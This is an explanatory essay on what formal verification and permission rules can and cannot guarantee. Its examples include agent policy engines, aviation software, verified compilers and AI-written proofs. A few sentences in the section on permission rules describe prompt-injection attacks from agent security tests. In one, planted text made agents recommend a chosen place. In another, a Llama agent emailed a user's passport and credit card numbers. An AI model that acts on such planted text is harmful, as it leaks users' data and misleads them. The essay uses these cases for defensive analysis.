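Companies can already buy agent services that use formal permission rules. Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about who may do what to which resource. *AutoCedar* (2026) cites a May 2026 post in which Amazon explains why it chose Cedar for its agent service, Bedrock AgentCore.

Cedar's evaluator, which applies the rules to a request and returns "allow" or "deny", is formally verified, according to Metere. If the shop's rule forbids unapproved refunds above $100 and the agent requests $150, the proof is a good reason to expect "deny". It is not evidence that the shop chose the right limit or that every refund request reaches Cedar.

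The daily rule also depends on software outside the proof. Cedar evaluates each request using the data sent with it, so the shop's program must add up the day's earlier refunds and send the total. If that program sends 0 instead of 60, Cedar will correctly apply the rule to the wrong number and allow the second refund. A vendor may therefore truthfully advertise a "formally verified policy engine" without having verified the agent that uses it.

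*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar rules. Cedar's analysis software checks each draft for formal problems, such as rules that conflict or have no effect. It doesn't check whether the draft matches the intent of the original text. A second language model judges that, and it can make mistakes.

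### Rules about permission and rules about meaning

Most of the successful rules concern permissions, such as which files an agent may open, which accounts it may pay, or which bookings it may change. Software can check these rules against the tool call and the company's records. It is much harder to write a formal rule for whether a message is misleading or whether the user wanted a payment.

Engineers often use a permission as a substitute for intent. In AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues treated a recipient as intended if the user had named it. This rule worked fairly well in banking, where completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79 to 71 percent. In tests with the messaging service Slack, it stopped every attack, but completion fell from 90 to 14 percent. Slack users make requests such as "summarize the article Bob posted and send it to the team", which require the agent to open a link that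 the user never typed. The user never typed an attacker's link either, so the rule cannot distinguish between the two.

The substitute can also be too permissive. A Llama agent emailed a user's passport and credit card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The user had not asked it to send those numbers, but the rule checked only the address. Other attacks needed no tool call. In four of the five attacks that succeeded in the travel tests with the first model, the planted text got the agent to recommend a particular place.

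ShieldAgent uses a language model to decide whether each condition in a rule is true. Because the model can judge meaning, rules can cover the content of a message, but their inputs are only as reliable as the model's judgment. ShieldAgent was right about 86 percent of the time on cases where an agent had made something up, and 93 to 95 percent on failures to follow instructions. If the model wrongly classifies the refund agent's message as honest, the formal rule will approve it, a problem similar to that of the insulin monitor with the faulty sensor.

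The shop could avoid relying on that judgment by restricting what the agent may send. For example, it could require the agent to use prepared messages when writing about refunds, with the amount and date copied from the payment record. Software can check that a message matches one of these forms and contains the right amount and date. The shop's lawyers could check the wording once, before any customer sees it. The agent could no longer answer unusual questions about refunds and would have to pass those customers to a person.

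## Evidence on false assurance

A report that a system complies with its behavioral model can mislead for four different reasons, which the insulin pump illustrates.

| What goes wrong | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is wrong | The rule allows 100 units in 4 hours when the safe limit is 10 | A clinician who compares the rule with what patients need |
| An environment assumption fails | The sensor reads 140 when the patient's glucose is 60 | A second measurement, such as a finger-prick test |
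| The checking tool errs | The proof software crashes, and another program reports success | A deliberately faulty pump that the tool ought to reject |
| Readers take the result to cover more than it does | The company verifies the monitor, and a hospital believes the whole pump is safe | A plain statement of which parts the proof covers |

The Cambrian line failure came from a failed assumption about a display, while the errors in automatically translated airline policies were wrong specifications.

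### The 1993 landing accident in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two people died. The software had held back two of the aircraft's means of slowing down, as it was designed to do in flight.

Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and reverse thrust directs engine power forward. Either can be deadly in flight. In 1991, a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after reverse thrust engaged in the air, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's software therefore applied two rules:

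- The spoilers may open only if each main landing gear carries at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots.
- Reverse thrust may engage only if each main landing gear carries at least 6.3 tonnes.

The pilots expected a crosswind, so they landed fast and with the aircraft tilted to the right. The right wheels touched down first, and water on the runway kept them from spinning up. The left wheels followed about nine seconds and 750 meters later, on a runway 2,800 meters long. Until then neither rule allowed the software to act, and the pilots could not override it.

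Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the changing wind, but they also cited the design features that limited the use of the brakes. The sensors correctly detected that the left landing gear was carrying too little weight, but under the rules, that counted as a sign that the aircraft was still flying.

A proof that the software followed its two rules would have succeeded, and a run-time monitor checking the same rules would have detected no violation. A model could have revealed the problem if it had included landings on one wheel and a rule that braking must start soon after touchdown. Airbus later lowered the required weight. This made braking available sooner but left less protection against opening the spoilers in flight, and no proof can determine the right balance.

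### How well people read formal rules

If a provider files a behavioral model as a declaration, the assessor has to judge whether a system that obeys its rules would be safe. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people make this kind of judgment.

Sixty-two adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for temporal rules that includes numbers and time intervals. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win the game, no plan could satisfy the rule, or a plan could satisfy the rule and still lose. They earned about 67 cents for each correct answer on top of a $5 fee.

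Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers. They also leaned toward approval. They were right significantly more often than wrong when a rule was good, but usually wrong when it allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but their scores varied widely and they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

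Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to real systems. Their participants were new to the task and lost nothing by approving a bad rule, whereas an assessor would have more time and practice, and more at stake. But an assessor would face the same kind of question, usually about longer rules. The researchers also examined 25 papers that described temporal rules as easy for people to interpret, and none of the papers had tested this claim on anyone but its own authors.

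In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a simpler notation that expresses order but not clock times. They had attended a talk where the speaker explained the logic incorrectly and the audience, including people who knew the logic, did not notice. They surveyed 90 students to find common mistakes, then tested three more groups.

| Group | Wrong when writing a formula from English | Wrong when explaining a formula in English |
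|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without that word, the insulin pump's low-glucose rule would apply only to the first reading, and a pump could give a forbidden dose at every later reading and still pass. About half of the 57 students misread "until". In this logic, "the alarm sounds until a nurse responds" also requires that a nurse eventually respond, which no pump can guarantee.

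An assessor with the researchers' error rate of 15 percent would misunderstand three out of 20 rules on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of understanding all 20 would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4 percent. The true error rate could be lower, because the survey used questions that people had gotten wrong before, or higher, because its formulas were very short.

The researchers surveyed made few mistakes when asked whether a particular run satisfied a formula. An assessor could therefore use software to generate runs that a model permits, such as a 9-unit dose at a reading of 71, and ask a clinician whether each is acceptable. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing people examples, but they have not tested whether this improves approval decisions. When they reanalyzed the survey answers, they again found that people had more trouble recognizing violations than compliance.

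### Faults in verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data consistent across several servers.

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer that connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when it did not |
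| The specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was already true, so it could never fail |
| The verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover crashed |

The fault in the build tool could make any program pass, including one that asserted something false. It was in a small program that stopped reading the prover's output before reaching the error message, not in the prover itself.

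One of the two specification faults was an omission. IronFleet's servers ignored duplicate requests, but the specification did not require them to. The researchers disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. In an insulin pump, the same omission could turn one request for 5 units into two doses. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that the property they had set out to prove did not include this protection. A user who did not know how they had defined that property could still have relied on a guarantee that did not exist.

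Nearly all of the faults were in components at the edges of the proofs, typically only a few hundred lines long. In one case, code generated from a verified program crashed because it ran out of a kind of memory that the proof did not cover.

Fonseca and colleagues also give the best evidence for verification. In more than eight months, they found no errors in how the verified parts implemented the protocols that keep servers consistent, which are hard to program. Over one year, users and developers of four established unverified systems reported 12 such errors. The researchers explain that verified code can break a proved rule only if a programmer makes a mistake and a matching error in the specification or the tools hides it.

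Fonseca et al. (2017) warn against comparing total bug counts between verified and unverified systems, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with other techniques given the same resources. The SHOLIS project is a rare example of such a comparison. Proof found far more specification faults there than test writers did with similar effort.

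### Compilers and cryptographic software

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output matches the source program. Before 2011, a research team tested 11 C compilers, including CompCert, by feeding them random programs and comparing the results. The team found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, according to Fonseca and colleagues.

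Six of CompCert's bugs produced wrong results and came from an early stage of translation that the proof did not cover. Two others came from the formal model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. The testers found no errors in the verified stages that make programs faster after about six years of processor time, although they found errors in the equivalent stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to more of the early stage.

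Another team later extended the proof to programs compiled in separate pieces, which the original proof had not covered. They found a case in which the compiled program printed 2 instead of 0. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) identifies other places where errors could still enter, including the formal descriptions of the source and target languages and the way the compiler calls unverified algorithms.

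Conventional compilers can also be very reliable when their task is simpler. In a later test, two of them compiled a million random programs with their optimizers off, without a detected mistranslation. CompCert's proof therefore seems to matter most where the compiler does complicated work.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries promoted as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a proof of a false statement.

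Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, answered an earlier version of this criticism in February 2026. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code and that its documentation lists what the proofs cover. Kobeissi's final revision appeared in June, which partly explains why the two accounts differ. They may also differ over whether a faulty specification counts as a bug in verified code.

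Bhargavan gives a longer record for an older library, HACL*, which has 245,000 lines of verified code. Over nine years of use, its developers found errors in the specifications twice, while users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Bhargavan argues that proofs let reviewers concentrate on such places. That works only if reviewers know where the verified part ends, and Cryspen has begun to revise its documentation to make that boundary clearer.

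Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects handled these failures differently, including in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they automatically reran the proofs when the code changed.

### Proofs written by AI

All of these proofs took people years to write. AI can now produce many proofs about short programs in minutes. Much of the research uses Dafny, a language in which a programmer writes code along with statements of what it must achieve, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that an AI model often does not need to write out a long proof because the verifier reasons automatically. *AxDafny* (2026) cites a 2024 tool that completed 50.6 percent of a standard set of Dafny problems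 and a 2026 tool that completed 86.2 percent.

These problems supply the program and its specification, so the AI only has to write the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) set a harder task, in which a model had to write both the program and the proof for each of 12,504 formal specifications in three languages.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) measured progress on CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems in the proof language Lean. For each problem, an AI system must turn an English description into a formal specification and prove that this specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. When CLEVER appeared in 2025, the best systems completed one problem. By the spring of 2026, AI agents completed up to 59. On the problems whose fixed parts were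 sound, up to 96.2 percent of attempts produced an acceptable specification and a proved program.

The other problems had faults that made them impossible to solve honestly. The agents reported errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Many of the 80 were too permissive. An earlier automated test had flagged only 18 problems as defective. Another 13 English descriptions had more than one reasonable reading, so an agent could write a valid specification and still fail the comparison.

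Experts therefore wrote faulty specifications for about half of a set of exercises, most of which take only a few lines to describe. They were preparing a research benchmark rather than a safety-critical product, so they probably reviewed each specification less carefully than a pump maker would. But a pump maker's requirements are also much harder to state.

### Trivial, incomplete and fitted specifications

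A proof may establish almost nothing if the specification is very weak. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write Dafny programs for 164 short problems, ten times each, using instructions from an earlier research project. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but only 1.9 percent of the accepted ones contained a guarantee that referred to the separate specification.

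About 95 percent of the programs had no statement of what the result must be. The verifier had checked some things, such as whether each program eventually finishes, but not whether it gave the right answer. The 1.9 percent is not an estimate of how many proofs were worthwhile, because it would exclude a useful guarantee written directly into the program. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting one figure for "verified" programs, not the earlier project, whose instructions never asked for such guarantees.

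The paper's own system rejects any program whose guarantee does not refer to the specification. Even so, 11 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 15 percent failed on another. Such a failure usually suggests that the specification left something out.

One of their examples is a program that must find the largest number in a list. Three possible specifications show how an incomplete one fails:

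- The result is at least 0. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.
- The result is at least as large as every number in the list. A program that returns 100 for the same list passes.
- The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it. Only 7 passes.

An AI model that writes a specification from a program can copy the program's mistakes, the same risk that engineers took at Sizewell B. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this by giving models incorrect programs. In one setting, 17 of GPT-5.4-mini's specifications wrongly accepted a program because they copied its error, and 12 because they were too weak. In another setting, the counts were 21 and 13. Much more often, the faulty code failed to satisfy the specification. But only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification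 that was both well formed and consistent with the original requirement. As with a learned component, a provider can reduce the risk of copying mistakes by writing the specification first.

### Whether cheap proof moves the cost to the specification

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as AI gets better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck shifts to turning what people want into the right specification. *claimcheck* (2026) makes a similar argument, and in its tests, every Dafny specification that the researchers had labeled defective still passed verification.

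The CLEVER results support this claim for small problems, where the agents could prove most things and faulty specifications were the main obstacle. Results on harder problems count against it. AxDafny verified only 28 percent of the difficult tasks in a set based on competitive programming. On VeriContest, a set of Rust problems published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92 percent of the problems but completed only 14 percent of the proofs, even when given the specification and the code. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), which cites these figures, calls proof the bottleneck. Its own approach uses a different verifier, and newer models will probably narrow the gap.

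The insulin company's monitor would be more like the small problems, because its rules need only a few comparisons and a running total. An AI system could probably prove them today, and the company would spend most of its effort choosing the limits. For a large control program, proof could still take a lot of work. None of these studies measured how many hours people spent on each part of the work, which would be the most direct test of the claim.

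AI can also make specifications easier to check. Agents found the errors in CLEVER, and people only had to confirm them. With claimcheck, one model explains a specification in plain English without seeing the requirement it came from, so it cannot simply repeat the requirement. The tool then compares the explanation with the requirement. Verus-SpecGym warns that AI judges can miss subtle errors, so it turns each specification into a program and runs it on test cases. This works well for programming exercises with known answers, but a clinician would have to supply the answers for an insulin pump.

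Some of the SHOLIS engineers noticed wrong requirements because they had to understand each one exactly to prove it. If AI writes the proofs, the company may lose that close reading unless it assigns someone to do it. A regulator that receives many more proofs for the same money could also gain confidence faster than the specifications improve.

### Whether safety standards reduce accidents

Even a well-designed mandate might not make products safer. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper about a 2014 workshop, Graydon and Holloway conclude that little is known about whether existing standards for safety-critical software work. They call reliance on an untested standard an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data needed to judge the results.

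It is also unclear what it means for a standard to "work". A standard might limit the uncertainty about a system's safety, or it might only prevent certain known mistakes. It might teach developers good practice, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give an assessor grounds to demand a better design. A requirement for behavioral models could do some of these things and not others. For example, it might discourage careless firms from applying even if no assessor ever found a fault by reading a model.

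Aviation's excellent safety record does not prove that its strict software standards made it safe. Careful companies might build safe software without the standards, and some workshop participants thought the best teams would. Assessors also differ in how strictly they apply the same standard, and manufacturers have worked under several versions. A standard that suited older aircraft may be less suitable for more complex and autonomous ones.

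Accidents are also too rare for an easy comparison. Suppose that a standard halves the rate of fatal software failures, from two to one in 10 million hours. Researchers would need about 70 such failures to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Observing that many would take roughly 230 million hours of operation with the standard, plus another 230 million hours without it that no regulator would allow.

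Many standards mainly require activities, such as reviews and tests, rather than measured properties of the finished software. Ladkin, in *The Use of Formal Methods*, writes that nobody has reliably shown a causal connection between development methods and product quality, which also depends on how well people apply the methods. In one of Ladkin's examples, an experienced engineer and a summer intern each prove that a design meets its requirements. Both have used formal methods, but an assessor would have much less reason to trust the intern's proof. The company might also change the design after the proof, or a compiler might translate the program incorrectly.

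Accidents are rare, so researchers can more easily study events that happen more often. They could plant known faults in a product and count how many each kind of check finds, much as Fonseca and colleagues altered IronFleet to see whether its verifier would detect the changes. Graydon and Holloway warn that companies keep much of the relevant data confidential and that representative developers are hard to recruit. They also distinguish correctness from safety. A check could catch every planted violation of the A320's two rules and still miss the flaw in the rules themselves that contributed to the Warsaw accident.
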